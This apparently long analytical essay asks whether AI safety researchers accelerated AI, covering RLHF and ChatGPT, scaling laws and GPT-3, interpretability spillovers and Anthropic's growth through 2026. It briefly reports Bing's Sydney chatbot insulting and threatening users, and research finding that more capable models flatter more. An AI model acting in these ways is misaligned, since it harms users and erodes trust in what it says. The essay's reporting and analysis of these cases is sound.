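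The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in three sizes. The contractors preferred answers from the smallest, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models were the same size, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often on tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should only contain facts from the text supplied.

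The RLHF run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for what OpenAI's customers wanted, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training bigger ones. They presented this as good news for safety, because companies are more likely to adopt an alignment method that costs little and doesn't make the product worse. The same qualities made the method very attractive to a company trying to sell a language model.

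The most striking result is that the small model beat the big one, but this overstates the effect of RLHF, because the small model had also learned from the contractors' example answers. A fairer test compares the full-size InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had learned from example answers but had no RLHF. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but it doesn't measure how much better the answers were or whether customers would have paid more for them.

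Researchers outside the movement were also teaching language models to follow instructions. In 2021 Google researchers published a dataset called FLAN, and a group organised by the company Hugging Face published one called T0. Both consisted of standard language tests rewritten as instructions for supervised training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on each dataset, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly 80% of the time. This was partly because standard tests consist mostly of sorting text and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Google might have closed much of this gap by collecting better examples, without reinforcement learning.

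InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, but it was not always safer. The team prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and when users explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Later models learned to refuse such requests, which the same general method could teach them to do.

### ChatGPT and the reaction to it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and anyone could use it for free. Its model was stronger than the original GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF to hold a conversation. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and said they couldn't recall a consumer internet app growing faster in their twenty years of following the industry.

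ChatGPT made competition between AI companies fiercer within ten weeks of its release, whether or not it brought AGI closer. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red", and Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and the next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April.

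### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without RLHF?

Christiano published a defence of his RLHF work in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling and replied that "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF", and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He said he had been telling people for about two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, Christiano had doubted this, reasoning that if the commercial gains were so large, people who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it.

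Christiano thought changes other than training on human feedback explained most of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had built it to talk directly to users, whereas earlier models were mainly for software developers, and it was much easier to try. The underlying model had also improved considerably since 2020 without the public noticing, so people discovered several years of progress at once. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to human feedback. He expected that the public would have caught up soon even without ChatGPT, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

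Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who led the team that Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. He was sure Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. The only other lab Habryka knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. If Habryka was right about Schulman, neither Schulman nor Anthropic counts as a replacement for the safety movement as a whole.

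OpenAI happened to release two models that came close to a direct test. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another participant in the discussion had found several conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and noticed a big improvement when ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI said that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so the two models may have differed in more than the training method. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so if the two models really were close, that would suggest that reinforcement learning added little, but not that human feedback did.

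Someone else mentioned Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters and which had attracted many enthusiastic users. Its bots seemed to get their personalities from written prompts and supervised training on role-play. That would support Christiano, but the same person conceded that the company might have used RLHF on the underlying models. Role-play users are also easier to satisfy than search engine users, because they don't mind if a fictional character is rude or wrong.

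### What Sydney showed

Within days of the launch of Microsoft's new Bing, its chatbot, internally named Sydney, was insulting and threatening some users. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Habryka argued that Sydney was what a company got by using the next best thing to RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable".

This assumes that Sydney had no RLHF, which was a guess. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen suggested that Microsoft took an early copy of GPT-4 and hurriedly trained it on sample conversations. He noted that Microsoft had less than two and a half months after ChatGPT's release, that Sydney repeated itself in the way models without RLHF do, and that a Microsoft manager's description of the training didn't mention RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed the part of this about the model being an early GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had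 warned Microsoft that it needed more time to reduce strange and inaccurate answers. Roach, a reporter for Digital Trends, thought Sydney's behaviour showed that the warning was right.

Another guess, from an essay in Communications of the ACM, was that Microsoft had tried to attach its existing RLHF system to a newer model and found that it didn't work. A later New Yorker article described Microsoft using RLHF on GPT-4, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers, but this may have happened after Sydney's public failure. Branwen couldn't reconcile the article with the earlier reporting and admitted he might have been wrong about the training.

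Even if he was right, Sydney doesn't show that supervised training can't produce a good assistant. As one of Habryka's critics pointed out, text-davinci-002 had no reinforcement learning either, yet it didn't repeat itself as Sydney did. Microsoft may have used poor training examples. Sydney also read live web pages, including news stories about its own bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Microsoft also kept the product and, according to Roach, gradually relaxed the limits as the model improved.

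Still, Sydney supports a narrower claim, made by another participant before the launch, that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that large companies hold back chatbots for fear of bad answers. If so, comparing average quality, as Christiano did, misses much of the commercial value. A model that is excellent 99% of the time and abusive the rest may score well on average and still badly damage the company that releases it.

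RLHF therefore probably made ChatGPT easier to release and more pleasant to use. Without it, OpenAI could have launched a somewhat worse chatbot or waited to improve its supervised training. A free chatbot built on such a strong model would still have attracted many people. Christiano and Habryka later found that their estimates of how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT differed by only weeks, which suggests that they disagreed less about ChatGPT's overall effect than about how much of it to attribute to RLHF.

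One critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters. The same is true of the harm. He thought the best argument against his own impact was that many of the follow-up ideas, such as debate, hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to need much stronger models, so he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else.

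Christiano was more frank about the commercial side in a later interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. The podcaster Patel asked him whether alignment was also a kind of capabilities work. Christiano agreed that some degree of alignment makes AI "much more usable", and that if alignment were bad enough, people wouldn't build AI systems at all. He called RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration", meaning that he had hastened a technique he expected to arrive anyway. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been slightly harmful on balance, but he wasn't sure, because it had also got governments to start preparing. He still thought alignment research reduced the risk of an AI takeover by enough to more than make up for speeding up AI development.

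### What human feedback does now

By 2025, human preferences were only one of several signals that labs used in training. In late 2022, Anthropic had published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of answers against a list of written principles. The model replaces many of the human judgements about harm, though people still choose the principles.

Labs also came to rely heavily on rewards that a computer can check. A program can test whether a mathematics answer is correct or whether code runs properly, then reward the model without needing a human rating. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, described this approach when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It still used reward models based on human preferences in a later stage, to make answers more helpful and less harmful. Labs in 2025 and 2026 roughly follow this division. They use automatic checks for much of the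 training in mathematics and programming, and human and AI judgements for tone, helpfulness and refusals, where there is no single correct answer to check against. The labs don't publish enough to show how much each contributes.

The large recent gains in mathematics and programming therefore depended less on human preferences than ChatGPT did. The early RLHF projects may still have contributed by giving OpenAI practice in applying reinforcement learning to large language models. But game-playing programs had been learning from automatic scores long before that, and a lab could have taken the idea from them.

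### Is alignment what the market wants anyway?

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2025) accepts that RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch, and treats it as an example of a general problem. Companies want their models to be polite, reliable and obedient because customers, governments and journalists want this. Nielsen therefore calls alignment work "market-supplied safety", and argues that this work makes powerful AI easier to sell and so brings it closer. Meanwhile, the safety measures that no company profits from, such as stopping the spread of dangerous technologies, get too little attention.

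Nielsen fears that very capable AI will help people discover cheap ways to cause mass death, and that even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The techniques that make a chatbot polite can also make a military system obey its commanders, and bad actors can retrain a model to remove its restrictions. Nielsen would like safety researchers to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions outside them.

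Someone who considers losing control of AI the worst danger can accept much of this and still want alignment research, because it addresses that danger. Christiano took roughly this view when talking to Patel. He agreed that alignment can worsen other harms, for example by helping authoritarian governments, but thought it would be crazy to hold back alignment before holding back the rest of AI development.

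If Nielsen is right, companies would have funded much alignment work without the safety movement, though this applies more to work done after ChatGPT than before it. By 2023, any company with a chatbot had an obvious reason to invest in RLHF. In 2017, companies were funding very little of it, and a few people worried about AGI developed it years before most companies saw a use for it. Their work is therefore more likely to have changed the timing than similar work at a lab today.

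Christiano thought critics were wrong to focus on training with human feedback. He saw a better case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train large language models in the first place.

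## Did safety researchers speed up AI through scaling and other research?

Safety researchers did speed up AI, mainly through scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power). Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI measured how reliably scaling improved language models, then led the training of GPT-3, which convinced much of the industry that scaling worked. Other companies were also moving toward scaling, so this work probably sped up AI by only about a year. Research into the inner workings of models seems to have advanced capabilities much less.

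### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded each one's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it is higher when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training data, the loss L followed a simple formula:

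L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which lowers it by about 5%. Increasing the number a hundredfold should lower the loss by about 30%. Halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

These returns were poor but predictable, and the predictability mattered more to anyone paying for a model. A lab could train a few small models and estimate the loss of a big one before buying the computing power. Similar formulas held for the amount of data and computing power, while details such as the number of layers made little difference. The formulas didn't predict which new abilities a lower loss would bring.

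*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) cites a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu, who noticed the pattern before OpenAI's researchers did. The OpenAI team recommended using most of any extra computing power for larger models and relatively little for more data. But in 2022 a DeepMind team found that labs should increase model size and data at about the same rate, so some labs had been building models larger than they needed.

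### Who built GPT-3

OpenAI tested the prediction on a much larger model within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every word. The model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. On one set of trivia questions, it scored 64% with no examples and 71% with several.

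Dario Amodei "designed and led the research", according to the paper's list of contributions. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had also led the scaling-laws research, predicted that a giant model would keep improving and helped decide how large to make it. Six of the 31 authors later co-founded Anthropic: Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark. The first four also co-wrote the ten-author scaling-laws paper.

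Without Amodei's group, OpenAI would have had other people who wanted larger models. Brown and colleagues describe Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling, and Alec Radford had first shown that language models could learn from examples in a prompt. Neither joined Anthropic. But Amodei's group ran the project, and someone else would have had to take it over.

### Why people worried about AI made it larger

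The GPT-3 paper argues for scaling on the practical grounds that collecting thousands of examples for every new task is expensive and that people need far fewer. It also thanks Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano for early discussions of scaling. Both wanted to supervise advanced AI through methods such as debate, which work only if a model can follow an argument.

Irving set out the safety case more fully after moving to DeepMind. He was the last author of *Scaling Language Models* (2021), in which Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They call the development of safe AI "a central motivation" of their work. In their view, to do what people want in subtle cases, a machine has to be able to discuss those cases with them. They also believe that methods like debate would let people supervise difficult work by breaking it into pieces small enough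 to check, and that these methods also require highly capable models.

This was a reasonable argument for building a better model than the ones available in 2019, but it has no natural stopping point. Whenever a safety method fails because the model is too weak, the failure is a reason to build a stronger one. A lab could also follow the argument without publishing its results or selling the model.

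OpenAI's staff fought over whether to release its models. In 2019 the company held back the largest version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, for about nine months because it feared misuse. Alexander describes years of office politics between a pro-safety faction under Amodei and a pro-business faction under Greg Brockman, and says the pro-business faction usually won. He portrays Amodei as anxious, almost paranoid, and constantly insisting that their work was too dangerous to release.

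In June 2020 OpenAI began offering customers access to GPT-3 over the internet while keeping the model itself private. This made misuse easier to control but did little to slow competitors, because the GPT-3 paper had already described the model's size, its training data and its performance. If the aim was to study a dangerous technology before others had it, publishing the paper was probably a bigger mistake than selling access.

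### Would Google have scaled up as soon?

Google was already building large models, but most of its biggest ones were sparse. A sparse model uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each word, so it costs far less to train and run than an ordinary model of the same size.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 billion |
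| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| June 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion, sparse |
| January 2021 | Switch | Google | over 1 trillion, sparse |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion |
| December 2021 | GLaM | Google | 1.2 trillion, sparse |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion |

Google had what it needed to build something like GPT-3. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) presented Google's chatbot Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, released in the same month as the scaling laws. They found that versions of Meena that predicted text better also held more sensible conversations. *GShard* (2020), which describes Google's sparse translation model, cites the Baidu paper on predictable scaling, so Google's researchers could have learned about predictable scaling from people outside the AI safety movement.

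The sizes of earlier models give a rough idea of how far ahead OpenAI was. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and a year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion, about eleven times as many. At that rate, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, eight or nine months after OpenAI did.

The true delay could have been longer. GPT-2 was also OpenAI's work, with Amodei among its authors, so the movement contributed to the trend itself. Each step also cost much more than the last, so executives might have hesitated to pay for the next one without the scaling laws or GPT-3's results. Even with GPT-3's example to follow, Google took almost two years to publish a larger ordinary model, although it announced LaMDA, a somewhat smaller dialogue model, in May 2021.

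DeepMind moved faster than its publication dates suggest. Rae and colleagues trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper, and published it a year later. DeepMind had underestimated scaling in 2019, and GPT-3 may well have changed that view. Because of Irving's role, DeepMind was also not a replacement entirely independent of the movement. Microsoft, Nvidia and the rest of Google were independent of it, and Rae and colleagues mention a 530-billion-parameter model that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in October 2021. A delay of about a year therefore seems more likely than either no delay or a very long one.

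### When outsiders use interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, partly in the hope of detecting dangerous behaviour. In 2022 a team at Anthropic argued that much of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt comes from components called induction heads. These find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a story has already mentioned Captain Varga, an induction head makes "Varga" more likely the next time "Captain" appears.

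A group based mainly at Stanford used this finding to design a rival to the transformer. Transformers use an operation called attention to compare every word in a text with the others, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. State space models instead carry a running summary from word to word. They need much less computation for long texts, but they were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested two existing designs on a toy version of the induction head's job, recalling the symbol that had followed a special marker. They scored 36% and 7%, where guessing would score 5%. The group then built H3, a design with the missing abilities, which scored 100%. On ordinary web text, H3 almost matched a transformer of the same size, and a version that kept two layers of attention did better than the transformer.

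*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended these tests with Hyena, a design that uses no attention. Hyena needed 20% less computing power to match a transformer, but the models compared had 335 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

Both groups took from Anthropic an idea of what a good language model must be able to do, but they came up with their own designs. They might have found the weakness without Anthropic's help. Another of their tests measures whether a model can remember which items are paired together, and *Zoology* (2023) traces research on that ability in neural networks back to 1969.

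Critics in the movement saw H3 and Hyena as a warning about publishing interpretability research. A participant in the online discussion *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* admired Anthropic's work but thought publishing it had been "pretty harmful", and gave Hyena as an example of what it inspired. A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists the same improvement to state space models among interpretability's achievements.

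Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about H3, knew of no advance of this kind that had contributed to the best models. Another, on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, saw no major capability gain that depended on interpretability. However, Tri Dao, who worked on both designs, later co-created Mamba, a state space model, again using an induction-head test, and AI21 and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. The leading labs keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't rule out a similar influence on them.

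The discussion of H3 also produced a more general argument against interpretability, that capabilities researchers will tend to exploit any new understanding first because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and employs more people. Someone replied that when a goal is easy because there are many ways to reach it, one more adds little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem could be very valuable. The reply fits the modest results of H3 and Hyena, but it only supports interpretability if the field eventually solves a hard alignment problem.

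### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some research may count as safety work only because of its label. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety tests measured anything that ordinary capability tests did not. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

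Scores on about half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability. The correlation was 81% for a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and 82% for one of moral knowledge. More capable models tended to be worse at avoiding flattery, with a correlation of −67%, and to know more that could help someone build weapons. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, had a weak negative correlation with capability.

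A high correlation means that a lab can improve its safety score just by training a bigger model. It doesn't show that safety research made any model more capable, because the study compared finished models, not the research behind them. Ren and colleagues go further and call much research on supervising superhuman AI repackaged capabilities work. Their data don't establish this claim, but they give a reason to examine the methods used in that research. If the claim is right, capabilities researchers would probably have done much of that work anyway, so it deserves little credit for safety and only limited blame for acceleration.

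Safety researchers can also speed up AI by giving developers a target. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was intended to help people learn to supervise systems that know more than they do. Scores on it had a 78% correlation with capability, and AI companies adopted it to advertise how well their models reason.

A low correlation doesn't prove that research is harmless either, since a model that is harder to jailbreak may also be easier to sell.

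### Can so few people matter?

Defenders of safety research point out that few people do it and that most of them work on problems with no obvious use in making models more capable. By one estimate, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment around the beginning of 2023. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that there were only about 300 full-time alignment researchers worldwide. If each researcher contributed roughly equally to AI progress, such a small group could hardly have changed its speed.

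But some research contributions matter far more than others. Ten people wrote the scaling-laws paper, and it influenced how the whole industry spent its money. A commenter on the H3 post argued similarly about interpretability that few new ideas for improving models last, but one that does could have a very large effect, so a record of failures gives little reassurance.

Famous successes can also mislead, because nobody keeps a list of the alignment papers that no product team used. GPT-3 came from capabilities research that Amodei's group did at the centre of a leading lab, partly for safety reasons. It was not a safety project whose results leaked. The small number of safety researchers is therefore a fairly good defence of someone who studies deception in existing models, but it doesn't excuse people who led the training of larger ones.

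AI agents could make headcounts less informative, since one researcher may direct many of them. In 2022 OpenAI announced a plan to build AI systems that would do alignment research. A system that can design experiments and write code for alignment can usually do the same for capabilities, and a lab that fears falling behind will be tempted to use it that way. If alignment needs a different kind of thinking, a lab could train agents that are better at alignment than at capabilities research. Even then, safety staff would have a reason to want more capable agents, much as Irving and his colleagues wanted larger language models.

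## Did Anthropic speed up the race it was founded to make safer?

Anthropic almost certainly intensified the race among AI companies, and since 2025 it has probably also helped advanced AI arrive sooner. Its early caution was genuine and lost it customers. But rivals could still react to what they heard about its unreleased models, and the company became less cautious as it grew.

### The split from OpenAI

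The people who led the GPT-3 project soon left OpenAI. Dario Amodei left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them in founding Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* attributes the departures to "directional differences" over safety, which fits the years of arguments that Amodei's faction had mostly lost to Brockman's. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, left OpenAI's board because of the resulting conflict of interest, according to Landau-Taylor.

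In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised its first $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn led the round, joined by Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Dario Amodei said the company expected to focus on research at first. But he also described its goal as building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", so improving capabilities was part of the plan from the beginning.

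In 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 employees, it raised $580 million in a second funding round. The round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the largest donors to effective altruism. FTX paid $500 million, about 70% of all the money Anthropic had raised by then, for shares without voting rights. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

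Tallinn has defended his investment in Anthropic by arguing that well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising money. He thinks that if he and Moskovitz had refused, venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He concedes that having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He also spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety, so he expects to have more to give if AI advances quickly, when the money would be most needed.

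His argument is convincing for the first round, because Cohere, another language model startup, raised $125 million from ordinary venture investors in February 2022. The argument is less convincing for FTX's half a billion dollars, because few investors before ChatGPT would have put so much into a small research company with no product. Without FTX, Anthropic would probably have had to raise less or start selling its models sooner.

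### The case for another frontier lab

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out why people worried about AI should build it. The company expected AI to match people at most intellectual work fairly soon, and put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. It also believed that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well, and that researchers would have to experiment on the largest models to find out. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and methods such as debate need capable models, as Irving had also argued. Researchers would also need to learn how a method that works on one model changes when the model gets bigger. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, the world would need evidence of this, which could come only from studying large models.

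Anthropic's view is that access to another company's model over the internet would not be enough, because researchers need the model itself to study its inner workings or change how it is trained. This argument was strong in 2021, when outsiders could not download anything as good as GPT-3. It is weaker now that several companies let anyone download capable models, although the best models remain private.

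Anthropic also hoped to change how other companies behaved, through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the idea as showing that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. If customers prefer the model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes, or if employees and governments ask why one lab tests for bioweapons knowledge and another doesn't, the less careful lab has a reason to catch up on safety.

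All of this depends on the belief that somebody will build the technology anyway. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have labs focused on safety at the frontier. Amodei adds that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

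The argument about research supports a lab that trains and studies large models but sells little or nothing. Only the "race to the top" argument requires commercial success, because rivals don't copy a failing company. But rivals who watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety policies will also notice its products, and OpenAI and Google would probably respond to both.

The claim that AI is coming anyway becomes a weaker excuse as the company making it grows. Eleven people leaving OpenAI could reasonably assume that the industry would carry on much the same without them, but a market leader has less reason to assume that.

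Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in a 2023 statement, writing that it had to avoid letting safety-motivated research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while also avoiding so much caution that careful researchers only ever worked on outdated models. The statement did not explain how Anthropic would resist the pressure to go faster. Matuschak found it unpersuasive for this reason in a set of notes titled *Anthropic*, and argued that the founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Matuschak also found nothing in the statement about how the company's actions would affect other labs.

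### Holding back Claude

At first, Anthropic behaved as its founders had promised. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers in early 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

The delay was expensive for Anthropic, which might have had much of the attention ChatGPT received, and the investment that followed, if it had released its chatbot first. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that makes a stated intention believable because an insincere company wouldn't want to accept the loss. Anthropic could never recover its head start. Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote the paper, and its comparison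 with ChatGPT reportedly angered Altman enough that he tried to have her removed from the board.

The delay probably reduced public excitement about AI during 2022. It did less to slow research, because Anthropic went on improving Claude in private.

### Did rumours about Claude bring ChatGPT forward?

OpenAI may have released ChatGPT when it did because of Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times report from February 2023, says OpenAI's staff spent 2022 preparing to release GPT-4 early the next year, along with chatbots for trying it out. In mid-November, executives suddenly told them to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model, and ChatGPT was ready thirteen days later. Some executives feared a rival would release its own chatbot before GPT-4 came out. They also thought user feedback would help them improve the new model.

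The report doesn't name the rival, but Anthropic is the most plausible candidate, since it had a working chatbot and its founders still had friends at OpenAI. Meta's chatbot had already flopped. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that rumours about a chatbot at Anthropic had been spreading inside OpenAI.

Other accounts of the decision leave Anthropic out. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told CNBC that the executives spent a whole meeting debating whether ChatGPT was worth releasing, and that Altman was in favour of "just trying it" (interview reproduced by OODA Loop). Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been very impressed by it (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's leaders had an obvious reason not to tell journalists that they had rushed out a product for fear of former colleagues. But their accounts are compatible with the rumour,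 because executives who were unsure about releasing ChatGPT could have been persuaded by a rumour about a competitor.

If fear of Anthropic did lead OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT, it probably brought the chatbot boom forward by a few months at most. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, and the chatbots it had planned to release with GPT-4 would have been better than ChatGPT and would have caught the public's attention. A few months is still a large effect for one rumour, and Google and Microsoft began spending heavily in those months.

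Anthropic did not set off a race by releasing its chatbot, because it held the chatbot back. But holding back did not keep it out of the race if OpenAI was racing against that chatbot, which hardly anyone outside Anthropic had used. Amodei told the podcaster Patel in 2023 that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He is right about the public launch, but Anthropic may have contributed simply by existing, because after the split OpenAI had a competitor that knew how GPT-3 had been made.

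### A promise that may never have been made

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This policy covered publishing and did not commit the company to building weaker models than its rivals. Within a month, TechCrunch had obtained a document Anthropic was showing investors. In it, Anthropic described plans for a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

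Some supporters had a very different impression. Moskovitz believed that Amodei had committed Anthropic "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", as the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* recounts. After a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, Branwen similarly understood that Anthropic would train models as good as anyone's, use them for safety research, and release only its second-best work until somebody else had caught up.

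The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Critics accused the company of breaking a promise. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he had talked regularly to its senior staff before joining and had never heard of any such promise. He thought people had repeated an honest miscommunication until it sounded like a policy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* offered to bet against this explanation after talking to more of the people involved. Someone else was surprised that anyone had believed in the promise, since they thought no company with hundreds of employees and billions of dollars from investors could keep it for long.

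The investor document doesn't necessarily contradict the private assurances, since a company could train the best model in the world and sell a weaker one so that competitors gave up trying to catch it. But investors don't usually put billions of dollars into a company that intends to keep its product second-best, and Anthropic did not clarify the matter after the quarrel. Even if nobody lied, Anthropic benefited from the confusion, because people who thought they were supporting a lab that would stay behind the frontier gave it money, advice and a good reputation.

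The launch of Claude 3 Opus probably did little to speed up AI. GPT-4 was already a year old, newer versions of it beat Claude 3 Opus on some tests, and most respondents to a poll of LessWrong users didn't think releasing Claude had increased the danger. The dispute over the launch matters more as evidence of how long a safety-minded lab will hold back once it can take the lead.

### From second-best to first

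By 2026 Anthropic was clearly pushing the frontier. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) cited a securities filing showing quarterly revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing.

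Much of this growth came from coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Anthropic introduced its own, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to a Fudan University summary of an Anthropic report, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to the company's main software by May 2026, up from less than 10% before Claude Code.

Coding agents can speed up AI development in a way that ordinary chatbots can't, because AI research consists largely of writing and running software. A lab that builds a better agent can use it to build the next model, and so can any other lab that buys it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, both at Anthropic and across the industry. He now wants the whole industry to slow down.

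Claude speeds up research by less than its share of the code would suggest. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If an agent did all the coding instantly, the researcher could do at most 1.7 times as much (1 divided by 0.6). The gain could be larger if agents also take over some of the other work, or smaller if the lab has too few chips to run the extra experiments.

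Other companies would have built coding agents too. GitHub had sold an AI programming assistant based on OpenAI's technology since 2022, and OpenAI released a tool much like Claude Code in April 2025, two months after Anthropic did. Anthropic therefore probably didn't bring coding agents forward by years. But programmers widely preferred Claude for much of 2025, and OpenAI and Google might have improved their own agents more slowly if they hadn't been losing customers to it. It seems plausible that Anthropic sped up coding agents by several months, which would matter more than the same speedup did with ChatGPT if each generation of agents helps to build the next.

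### The commitment to pause

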